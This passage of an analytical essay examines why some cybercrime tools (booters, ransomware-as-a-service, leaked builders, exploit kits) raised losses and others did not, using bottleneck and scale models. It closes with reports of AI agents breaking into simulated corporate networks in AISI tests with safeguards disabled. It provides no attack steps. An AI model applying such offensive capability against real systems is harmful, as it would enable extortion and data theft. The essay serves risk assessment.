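Mirai gave booters another source of traffic. In September 2016 a network of devices hijacked by Mirai attacked the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, reportedly the largest denial-of-service attack up to then. At the end of the month Mirai's author published the source code on HackForums, apparently because he feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later a Mirai network attacked Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, and caused outages at Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix.

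The attack on Dyn seemed to confirm the fear that Mirai's free code would lead to many more attacks, but honeypot data can't show whether it did. Honeypots record reflection attacks, whereas hijacked devices send traffic straight to the victim. Reflection attacks did grow steadily from early 2017, but Collier and colleagues attribute most of that growth to a reflection method unrelated to Mirai. Booters began to move towards hijacked devices only around March 2019, more than two years after the code's release. They had little reason to switch sooner because they already had a cheap way of flooding their customers' targets.

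Large websites used companies such as Cloudflare and DDoS-Guard to filter out malicious traffic. Booters bought the same protection against attacks by their competitors. In 2018, an operator's Cloudflare account helped police find him. Attacks continued to harm people without such protection. In one study that Collier and colleagues cite, 89 per cent of American victims of reflection attacks were home users.

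Nobody has a yearly record of what these attacks cost. Total losses may have stayed small while attacks multiplied, because a home user who loses a connection for ten minutes suffers little financial harm. Booters therefore probably count as absorbed, though the evidence is weak. They also helped make filtering a permanent expense for many websites, which would be a shift in the cost of defence, but those websites would have needed some of that filtering anyway because of large attacks by other people.

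### The ransomware developer and the affiliate

In ransomware-as-a-service, the developer supplies the malware, a payment site and a leak site, where the gang threatens to publish stolen files. An affiliate breaks into the victim's network, copies the files, encrypts the originals and shares the ransom with the developer. Breaking in takes more skill than ordering an attack from a booter, but affiliates can instead buy access from initial access brokers, who have already broken into company networks.

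Access to hacked networks has become cheap. Its average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ reported by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The firm blames an oversupply and cites stolen log-ins and AI-assisted tools among the causes. Access with full control of a large company's network still sells for much more. Brokers received about $14 million in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. That is less than 2 per cent of what victims paid in ransoms, and some of the brokers' customers were not ransomware gangs. If access had been the scarce part of the crime, brokers could have charged far more for it.

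Cryptocurrency removed the need for money mules. The victim buys Bitcoin and sends it to the criminal, and no bank can reverse the payment. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, found that 97 per cent of reported ransom payments were in Bitcoin. Companies that issue stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the dollar, can freeze them. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), from Chainalysis, says that other crimes have moved towards stablecoins but ransomware has largely stayed with Bitcoin.

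The crime grew much larger as a result. The gang behind the Trident Breach thefts needed more than 3,500 mules to steal $70 million. Between 2022 and 2024, American financial institutions reported $395 million of payments linked to one ransomware program, ALPHV (also called BlackCat). At the Trident Breach rate, moving that much through bank accounts would have taken about 20,000 mules.

### How much victims paid

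Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates yearly ransom payments by adding up those that reach addresses it has linked to ransomware gangs. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* gives the figures below for 2021 to 2023, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives those for 2024 and 2025. The first estimate for 2022 is calculated from a 24 per cent revision mentioned in ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. FinCEN's separate count uses the suspicious payments that American financial institutions must report.

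| Year | Chainalysis estimate | Chainalysis's first estimate | FinCEN payments | FinCEN incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983m | – | – | 1,403 |
| 2022 | $567m | about $457m | – | 1,206 |
| 2023 | $1.1bn | – | $1.1bn | 1,512 |
| 2024 | $892m | $813m | $734m | 1,476 |
| 2025 | – | $820m | – | – |

Chainalysis's estimates of ransomware payments rise as it identifies more of the gangs' addresses, so the apparent 8 per cent fall in 2025 may disappear. It expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million. Even so, its first estimate for 2025 was below the totals for both 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

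FinCEN's data go back further, but they include attempted payments and rely on banks to recognise a ransom. The report's summary gives a total of $2.4 billion for 2013 to 2021, while its methods section gives $1.56 billion from almost the same number of reports. Payments from 2022 to 2024 came to more than $2.1 billion, so the yearly average rose between 2.6-fold and fourfold, depending on which earlier total is right. Better reporting could explain some of this rise, which was far larger than the growth in internet users.

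A comparison with exploit kits supports the same conclusion. Cisco's generous estimate for the Angler exploit kit was $60 million a year, while ransomware victims altogether have paid several hundred million dollars every year since 2020.

Payments have not kept pace with attacks since then. Gangs claimed 50 per cent more victims in 2025 than in 2024, but the money they received fell by 8 per cent, so the average claimed victim brought in about 39 per cent less. If the 2025 total eventually reaches $892 million, that average will still have fallen by a third. The number of claims is a poor measure of attacks, though, because some gangs repost old victims or copy names from rivals' sites, as the security firm Arete told Chainalysis for *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*. Claims grew more slowly in the first half of 2026, when the security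 firm Bitdefender counted 4,641, up 6 per cent, according to Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

Fewer victims are paying. In *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks and negotiate with gangs, reports that nearly 80 per cent of its cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. The share that paid had risen slightly from the previous quarter but was still near its record low. Chainalysis also found that the share of victims who paid fell, from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 28.8 per cent in 2025. The two series cover different groups of victims, so combining them would produce a false trend.

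Ransomware victims who do pay are paying more. The median payment among Coveware's clients was $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026, up 167 per cent from the previous quarter. Chainalysis's median for 2025 was much lower, at under $60,000, because its data include many small victims who would never hire a negotiator such as Coveware.

### CL0P's five campaigns

Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) compares how the returns changed as the gang CL0P ran much the same operation five times between 2021 and 2025. Each time, the gang obtained a zero-day in software that many companies used to transfer or store files. It copied as much data as it could before anyone noticed, without encrypting any of it, then demanded money from each company separately for not publishing the data.

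| Software attacked | Year | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | – |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | Hundreds | Among the lowest | – |

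CL0P's MOVEit campaign hit about 20 times as many victims as its GoAnywhere campaign, but only two or three times as many paid. In the loss identity, attempts rose steeply and the success rate fell almost as steeply.

Circumstances specific to some campaigns explain part of the decline. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what CL0P had taken, and the Cleo data was not very sensitive. But the Oracle campaign should have favoured the gang, because victims generally could not tell what had been taken and the data was often sensitive, yet few victims even replied.

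Coveware concludes that companies have learned that paying gains them little. After paying, they still have to notify regulators and customers, they may still face lawsuits, and the gang may keep the data and demand money again. In 2026 someone leaked internal chats from the Silent Ransom Group, another gang that steals data without encrypting it, exposing the names of victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. Coveware's percentages come from its own clients, who get professional advice and may be more likely than other victims to refuse to pay.

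### The leaked ransomware builders

Several ransomware programs leaked, as Zeus had. The source code of Babuk became public in 2021, and Conti's source code and LockBit's builder followed in 2022. Anyone could then make working ransomware without giving a developer a share of the ransom.

Payments fell by 42 per cent in 2022, and incidents reported to FinCEN fell by 14 per cent. Both reached a record in 2023. This could be a delayed effect of the leaks, but if amateurs with free builders had caused the recovery, the money should have spread among many small operations. Instead, ten of the 267 ransomware variants FinCEN counted between 2022 and 2024 accounted for about $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion in payments. This evidence is indirect, and victims may have reported attacks with the leaked LockBit builder as attacks by LockBit, which is among the ten.

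The differences between variants also suggest that attackers were not limited by a lack of code. Phobos accounted for 202 incidents and $13.3 million, or about $66,000 per incident, while ALPHV's 353 incidents averaged $1.1 million. Both programs encrypt files, so most of the 17-fold gap probably reflects the choice of victims and the pressure the gangs could put on them. The leaks gave newcomers the encryption program but no stolen data and no large company to extort, so the leaks probably added little to the harm from ransomware.

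### Code, Bitcoin or extortion

Ransomware is the clearest shift of the five cases. Payments rose several-fold and have stayed high for years. They are direct evidence of money taken from victims, whereas the evidence for exploit kits was only infections and prices. The main doubt is whether ransomware added to crime or replaced other kinds, since some of the same people might otherwise have robbed bank accounts. But the bank thefts described earlier were too small for such a switch to explain most of the rise.

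Automated code can't be the main cause of large ransoms, because it was available well before them. In 2015 Tox offered ready-made ransomware and Angler was installing ransomware on a large scale, but the average ransom was only about $300.

Tox also took Bitcoin, so the payment method was not enough by itself. Bitcoin was probably necessary, though, because moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year through mules would have been very hard. Losing PayPal hurt booters because their customers could stop buying, whereas a company whose servers ransomware has encrypted has a strong reason to learn how to buy Bitcoin.

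The larger change after 2015 was in whom criminals extorted and what they threatened. By encrypting a whole company's systems, a gang could demand hundreds of thousands of dollars instead of $300, and stealing the data let it extort even companies that had backups. CL0P's later campaigns support this explanation. The gang still had zero-days, thousands of victims and Bitcoin, but its income collapsed once companies stopped believing that paying would help. Coveware expects gangs to return to encryption for this reason.

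The service model helped by letting many break-in crews use the same malware and payment site, though its separate contribution is hard to measure. Police disrupted ALPHV in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. The payments FinCEN recorded fell by a third in 2024, but incidents fell by only 2 per cent, so affiliates evidently found other suppliers or worked alone. By the third quarter of 2026, lone operators and the largest group each accounted for 6 per cent of Coveware's cases.

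Ransom payments are also only part of the harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused an estimated £1.9 billion of economic damage, about three times the ransoms that Chainalysis had traced worldwide that year. Refusing to pay reduces the gangs' income, but it doesn't prevent losses from the disruption. The casino company MGM Resorts refused to pay in 2023 and estimated its losses at more than $100 million, according to ASIS International.

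## Why some kits raised losses and others did not

Ransomware-as-a-service caused a clear and lasting rise in losses, and exploit kits probably caused one too. Mutation engines, banking-trojan builders and booters count as absorbed, with varying confidence, although some of them probably made defence more expensive. The work each tool left for the criminal to do helps explain the difference. The quality of the tools doesn't explain it. Dark Avenger's mutation engine was original programming, while exploit kits mostly reused exploits that other people had published, and a free copy of Zeus stole log-ins just as well as one that had cost thousands of dollars.

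### Criminals as entrepreneurs

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) compares cybercriminals to the founders of technology companies and divides the growth of a new crime into six stages. Preconditions make the crime possible, as online banking did for banking trojans. Barriers to entry, such as skill or equipment, keep most people out. Pathways to scale turn a trick that works once into a business, for example when criminals rent it to others. Bottlenecks slow that growth. Defenders may respond weakly or too late, which lets the growth continue. Finally, saturation stops it, often because too many criminals want the same victims or the same hijacked machines.

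The researchers pointed out in their Light Blue Touchpaper post announcing the paper that criminals cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so they have to pay for both wages and new products out of profits. They compared this to running a tech start-up with the finances "of an ice-cream stall". Blackhole's author presumably had to build up his $450,000 zero-day fund from subscriptions. A reader objected that most ordinary businesses used to start without outside money, and that a gang that loses its servers can now rent new ones and set them up automatically. The booters that reappeared within a day or two of a police seizure support the second point.

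Hughes and colleagues add that nothing protects a criminal's new idea from predatory rivals, and that legitimate technology companies hire away many of the people who could develop it. New methods therefore mature slowly, and many fail before they grow.

The table applies the six stages to the five kinds of kit.

| Stage | Mutation engines and virus kits | Exploit kits | Banking-trojan builders | Booters | Ransomware-as-a-service |
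|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | PC users who swap disks; scanners that rely on signatures | Browsers with out-of-date plug-ins | Online banking | Online games; badly configured servers | Companies that cannot work without their computers; Bitcoin |
| Barrier the tool lowered | Skill to write or disguise a virus | Skill to write exploits | Skill to write a trojan | Skill to assemble an attack network | Skill to write ransomware and run a payment site |
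| Pathway to scale | Free copying between hobbyists | Rented servers and bought visitors | Shared configuration files | Cheap subscriptions | Affiliates and access brokers |
| Bottleneck | Slow exchange of disks | Supply of vulnerable visitors | Money mules | Customers with little to spend; server managers | Victims' willingness to pay |
| Defenders' response | Emulation | Automatic updates; limits on plug-ins | Reversed transfers; fraud screening | Filtering; seizures; warning adverts | Backups; refusal to pay; arrests |
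| Saturation | Viruses reach PCs that already have them | Several kits compete for the same visitors | Far more log-ins than mules | Operators compete for the same customers | Companies learn that paying gains them little |
| Effect on losses | Absorbed | Probable shift, over by 2016 | Absorbed | Probably absorbed | Clear shift |

The bottlenecks fit the differences in losses better than barriers to entry do, because every tool in the table lowered a barrier to entry. Virus kits did not speed up the exchange of disks, and Zeus did not recruit mules. Ransomware gangs needed no mules, and once they threatened whole companies, many victims were willing to pay.

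Exploit kits fit this pattern less well. They automated the installation of malware, but infected computers sold very cheaply, which suggests that installation was not scarce. Installation may have been scarce until the kits drove the price down, or it may never have held criminals back much. Nobody recorded earlier prices that could show which is true.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take work on each victim. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, which reports Herley's talk on the paper, gives phishing as an example of a scalable attack. Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million messages costs barely more than sending five million.

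A later article, Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), puts this in symbols. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, an attack is scalable when C(2N) is much less than 2 × C(N). For all other attacks, C(N) grows in proportion to N. Most known types of attack are in the second group, because even one step that needs a person's attention for each victim keeps an attack from being scalable.

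Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they must earn more from each. They need victims whose wealth is well above average and visible to outsiders. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull the average up. Targeted attackers therefore ignore almost everyone, which Herley uses to explain why so many people neglect security and come to no harm.

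Finding the right victims is also difficult. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the signs the attacker looks for must be 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among other people (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Herley compares this with mammograms, which are positive about 14.5 times as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it. With a test that accurate, only about one in 690 of the people the attacker picked would be worth attacking. Attackers also struggle to improve their test, because they need many past victims to learn what a good victim looks like.

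Ransomware is a good test of this theory. Angler's ransomware was a scalable attack with small ransoms, while later attacks on companies were targeted and earned far more from each victim who paid. Large companies suit a targeted attacker because their wealth is concentrated and easy to see. Access brokers made finding victims even easier, because a gang can choose them from the brokers' price lists.

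The theory also helps explain the poor returns from CL0P's mass campaigns. A scalable attack is hard to hide, and it alerts both defenders and rival criminals. CL0P had automated the break-ins, but it still had to persuade each company separately to pay.

### Attackers who avoid work

A criminal with an exploit that still works has little reason to develop another. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turn this observation into a formula for how long an attacker will wait before doing so. Developing an exploit is expensive, but keeping one in use takes little effort, because criminals can disguise their malware again in minutes with automatic tools. The old exploit also loses value slowly, as owners patch their computers. If N computers have the flaw at the start and owners patch at a rate λ, then N × e^(−λt) still have it after time t. An earlier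 study cited in the paper found that patching 90 per cent of vulnerable computers may take more than six months.

The attacker's best waiting time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ))

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from one computer, M is the number of extra computers the new exploit would reach, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The formula holds when the expression inside the logarithm is at least 1. A higher cost makes the attacker wait longer, and a larger number of extra computers shortens the wait. If the old exploit already works on a certain version of a program, a second exploit for the same version reaches hardly any extra computers, so mass attackers should seldom bother with one.

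Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, collected in July 2013. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether the later attack used a new flaw. About 20 per cent of pairs that were 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. Attackers generally reused one flaw far more often than they moved to another in the same version of a program.

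Attackers used two different flaws in Internet Explorer 7, but the extra exploit took almost no work because it was nearly a copy of the other one with the variables renamed. This apparent exception therefore supports the model, which predicts that attackers will add an exploit when doing so takes very little effort.

The evidence for the model is otherwise modest. The model explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues admit that the same pattern could arise if only a few people can write good exploits and they have no time to write more, or if criminals have trouble finding suppliers for the other parts of an attack. But other data show the same concentration. In a study described in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018), attackers used two of 20 zero-days in millions of attacks and most of the others in only a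 few dozen.

The collapse of exploit kits came three years after the data, so it offers a separate test of the formula. In the formula, faster patching (a larger λ) makes criminals wait longer before buying a new exploit, because owners will soon patch the new flaw too, leaving the exploit less time to earn back its cost. Kit operators behaved as predicted when browser makers sped up their updates, keeping their old exploits rather than hurrying to buy newer ones.

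Under the model, the pattern should fail if new exploits cost nothing, because attackers could then use any flaw at any time, even for a small gain.

### Maintenance and boredom

Renting out an attack creates work that has little to do with hacking. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained booters and a search of more than 70 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance. The largest booters have dozens of servers, which someone has to rent, configure, keep secure, and move when a hosting company throws the booter out. Other staff answer customers who can't work out how to pay.

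Few competent people want to manage the servers. The job is dull and earns little respect from other hackers, so people burn out and leave. A booter that loses its server manager can soon lose its reputation and then its customers. Forum moderators, who screen posts and ban troublemakers, are also poorly paid, often getting around $20 a month or nothing.

After the Zeus code leaked and became free, nobody could make much money by selling it. Sellers instead charged a monthly fee to configure the trojan for a customer's chosen banks and keep it running. This work had a market value because the free code did not replace it.

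There is better evidence that boredom limits individual businesses than that it limits total crime. Some tired operators may well have taken the chance to quit when police took down their booters in December 2022, but their customers soon moved to other booters. The interviews cover only people willing to talk to researchers, and nobody has measured how many fewer attacks happen when a server manager quits.

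### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose that a tool does a share *p* of the labour in a crime for nothing, and that the criminal can spend all the time saved on the remaining steps. Output then rises by a factor of at most

1/(1 − *p*)

Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. If the tool automates a step that uses 30 per cent of the labour, output can rise to at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, times its previous level. If it automates 90 per cent of the labour, output can rise tenfold.

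The tenfold rise is possible only if labour is the sole limit on the crime. For example, a gang that completes 100 bank thefts a year and can recruit enough money mules for 150 could increase its thefts by only half.

| Labour the tool makes free | Thefts the gang has time for | Thefts it can cash out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 143 | 143 |
| 50% | 200 | 150 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 150 |

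The tool that automates 90 per cent of the labour is far better than the one that automates half, but the gang earns no more with it. If the gang had been using every available mule from the start, none of these tools would have raised its income. The criminals behind the Torpig botnet were probably in this position, because they collected far more log-ins than they could have found mules for.

If a new payment method then makes mules unnecessary, the gang without a tool still completes 100 thefts, because it has no time for more, while the gang with the best tool goes from 150 to 1,000. Automation and a way around the bottleneck can each have little effect alone but a large effect together. This is one reason it is hard to say how much of ransomware's growth came from the service model and how much from Bitcoin.

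The calculation leaves out newcomers. If a tool doubles the number of gangs, the number of attempts could double too, but the new gangs would have to recruit from the same pool of mules. The calculation also assumes that time saved on one task can be spent on another, but a programmer with time to spare may not be good at recruiting mules.

Nobody has published a breakdown of a real gang's labour by task. But the booter operators in the interviews spent more than half of their time on maintenance, so a tool that did everything else could at most double their output, while one that did the maintenance could more than double it.

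### Predictions for a new tool

Four predictions follow for any new tool that automates part of a crime.

- Counts of variants and attempts will rise before losses do, and may rise without them. In 2010, for example, British online-banking losses fell while Symantec was counting hundreds of millions of malware variants. A tool that raised losses while the number of attempts stayed flat would contradict this prediction. It would probably be one that helped criminals choose richer victims or extract more from each.
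- If a tool leaks, more people will have it but few of them will earn much from it. The leaks of Zeus and of the ransomware builders both fit this. Income should go to people who supply whatever the leaked files lack, such as maintenance, fresh exploits or access to victims.
- Losses will rise when something removes the limiting step. That may be the tool itself, but it can also be a change that has nothing to do with crime. Virus kits had been available for years when email made the Anna Kournikova outbreak possible. An old tool can therefore become dangerous without any improvement to its code.
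- Defences that a platform imposes on everyone will work better than defences that each user has to choose. Automatic browser updates did more against exploit kits than years of advice to install patches. This should hold for attacks on software, but much less for fraud that relies on persuasion. British banks could screen every transfer, and criminals responded by telephoning the customers.

### Weaknesses in the pattern

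Five cases are a small sample, and they overlap. Exploit kits installed banking trojans and ransomware, so some of the harm from Angler is also harm from ransomware. Only bank theft and ransomware have yearly records of money lost, so the verdicts on the other cases rest on weaker evidence. All five are also famous tools. Kits that nobody bought left few records, and including them would lower the proportion of tools that caused a shift.

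A small group of researchers produced the work behind the explanation. Clayton and Collier worked on both *Silicon den* and the study of boredom, and Collier is also one of the three researchers who have applied the six stages to AI. Agreement among these studies therefore adds less support than agreement among studies by independent researchers would.

Accounts of individual attacks are also biased. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observe that almost every cybercrime gets reported as sophisticated, because the people describing it have incentives to make ordinary events look that way. A company that has lost its customers' data, for instance, would rather blame a highly skilled attacker than an old password. Such reports exaggerate the role of technical skill and give little detail about the dull or financial steps where the bottleneck may be.

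Hindsight is a more serious problem. Anyone who knows that ransomware raised losses and Zeus's leak did not can find a limiting step that fits. The idea explains nothing if "the limiting step" means whichever step criminals had overcome before losses rose. A fair test requires someone to name the step before knowing whether losses rose.

Herley came close to doing that in 2014. He wrote that turning access into money was the hard part of cybercrime and that the supply of mules limited password theft, and the British loss figures for the following years are consistent with this. But he was considering what criminals could take from ordinary internet users. He rated bank passwords as the best asset to steal, and described ransomware as another possible strategy that worked best against people without good backups. Gangs then turned to companies and found ways to extort even those with backups.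 Herley was right about the bottleneck but missed the crime that grew most, because the bottleneck did not apply to these new victims.

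## What AI agents automate that kits did not

The exploit kit Blackhole picked from a short list of exploits that its developer had supplied. If none matched the visitor's browser, the attack ended. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's instructions on a computer and returns the results. The model uses each result to choose its next action, so an agent can try another route after a failure, write a program to suit the system it has reached, and search for flaws that nobody has reported.

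An agent can also take over more of the work than a kit can. Suppose that breaking into companies and moving around inside their networks takes 60 per cent of a ransomware gang's labour. A free kit that does a sixth of this work, or 10 per cent of the total, lets the gang raise its output by at most 11 per cent. A free agent that does all of it lets the gang raise its output to at most 2.5 times the original level. The gang gets neither gain if its victims refuse to pay.

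The table compares the five kinds of kit with what AI agents had done in controlled tests by early December 2026.

| Step | Kits | AI agents in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | Left to the buyer, or to chance | The testers chose the target |
| Getting in | Tried a fixed list of exploits or passwords | Found routes that nobody had planted |
| Staying hidden | Changed the malware's appearance | Succeeded in about half of one set of tasks |
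| Moving through a company's network | Left to the buyer | Gained control of a protected section |
| Taking something of value | Captured bank log-ins or encrypted files | Stole data from a simulated company |
| Collecting the money | Ransomware services ran payment sites | No test |
| Laundering money, recruiting, avoiding arrest | Left to the buyer | No test |

Agents may help with the paperwork in the last row. Hughes and colleagues expect criminals to use the project management, finance and translation tools that AI companies build for ordinary businesses. But a money mule still has to open a bank account in a real name and risk prosecution.

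### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest range without human help.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional research company, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for models to find, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models started with a connection to the network but no log-ins, and had to gain administrative control of the section that held the research systems.

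GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78 per cent, 12 successes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

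The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them experimentally, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and it is the clearest difference between an agent and a kit.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's many caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Those differences could make a real company harder or easier to attack, since old equipment often has weaknesses.

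### Progress during 2026

An older range, The Last Ones, has a longer record. It simulates an attack on a weakly defended company in 32 steps, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the attack and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no technical skill from the operator. With that budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at about $85 (£65) a run. The best run by any model completed 22 steps, which would take a human expert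 about 6 of the estimated 14 hours needed for the whole attack.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take an expert 20 hours instead of 14, so these human comparisons are rough. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better and also finished Cooling Tower, a range based on an industrial control system.

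| Reported | Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
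| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |

Each model had only ten runs, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference. But the change from no completed attacks early in the year to reliable success on a harder network in December is too large for the small samples to explain.

AISI also measures a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or less than threefold a year. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. A separate study by Lyptus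 Research put the doubling time at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. These figures measure improvement on tasks that testers chose, and losses from attacks need not grow at a similar rate.

### When someone is defending

AI models have improved less at evading detection than at the other steps of an attack. In 2026 the security firm Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 85 per cent with Sol to 100 per cent with Astra on finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94 to 100 per cent on simulated network attacks. On evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, but the two testers may define the term differently, and Zero Energy had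 no active defenders.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 4.6 performed when attacking simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The networks, one of which had 30 machines, already contained traces of earlier intrusions. Without a defender, the model took over both networks in that part of the experiment. In some of the tests with a defender, it captured none of the "flags" that marked its goals. The experiment, from April 2026, used a model that could not finish The Last Ones, so a stronger attacker might do better, though a stronger defender might too.

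### Novices and professionals

To measure uplift, researchers would have to give the same tasks to two similar groups of novices, one with AI and one without, and compare how many tasks each group completed. A test of an agent working alone does not measure uplift, and AISI did not measure how much the Zero Energy models could help a human attacker.

The results are still some evidence of how much a novice could gain. Someone who could never have broken into Zero Energy, but could start the agent and pay $168, would go from almost no chance of success to a very good one. That person would also need a model without safeguards and a connection to the target's network. An expert would mostly save time.

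Evidence from outside the laboratory is less favourable to novices. In *Securing the age of AI*, an undated BCS interview, the British intelligence agency GCHQ describes attackers who targeted software suppliers and were believed to have "vibe coded" their attacks, meaning that they let AI write the code. Defenders stopped the attacks quickly because the attackers did not know enough about what they were doing. Kit customers similarly often failed at whatever the kit did not do for them.

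The comparison with professionals has a similar weakness. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks behind its time horizons and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. An estimate that an attack takes 20 hours doesn't show how often a professional would fail or whether they would set off the same alarms as the agent.

### Finding unknown flaws

Exploit kits used flaws that other people had found. In 2026 AI models began to find new ones in large numbers. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, credits Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious flaws. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the Chinese company Z.ai in August published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects along with its model GLM-5.3. The list averages about nine flaws per project, and somebody has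 to check and repair each one.

Criminals can't use a flaw until someone turns it into an exploit, and models differ more at building exploits than at finding flaws. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, it scored 54.4 per cent against 78.0 for Mythos 5. CyberGym uses flaws that are already known (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), so Z.ai's list is better evidence that GLM-5.3 can find new ones.

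The NCSC expects a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI exposes long-standing flaws in old software. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, advised organisations to update internet-facing systems first and to automate updates where they can, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Some old systems will never receive a fix, so their owners may have to replace them.

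Finding more flaws could leave people safer or less safe, depending on how quickly they install the fixes. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, suppose defenders find 80 and attackers independently find 50.

| Situation | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| Owners install every fix | 10 |
| Owners have installed half of the fixes | 30 |
| Owners have installed half of the fixes, and attackers learn about the rest from the fixes themselves | 50 |

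In the last row, attackers can exploit all 40 flaws whose fixes haven't been installed, and they have also found 10 of the 20 flaws that defenders missed. In that case, the defenders' discoveries have saved attackers some of the work of finding flaws.

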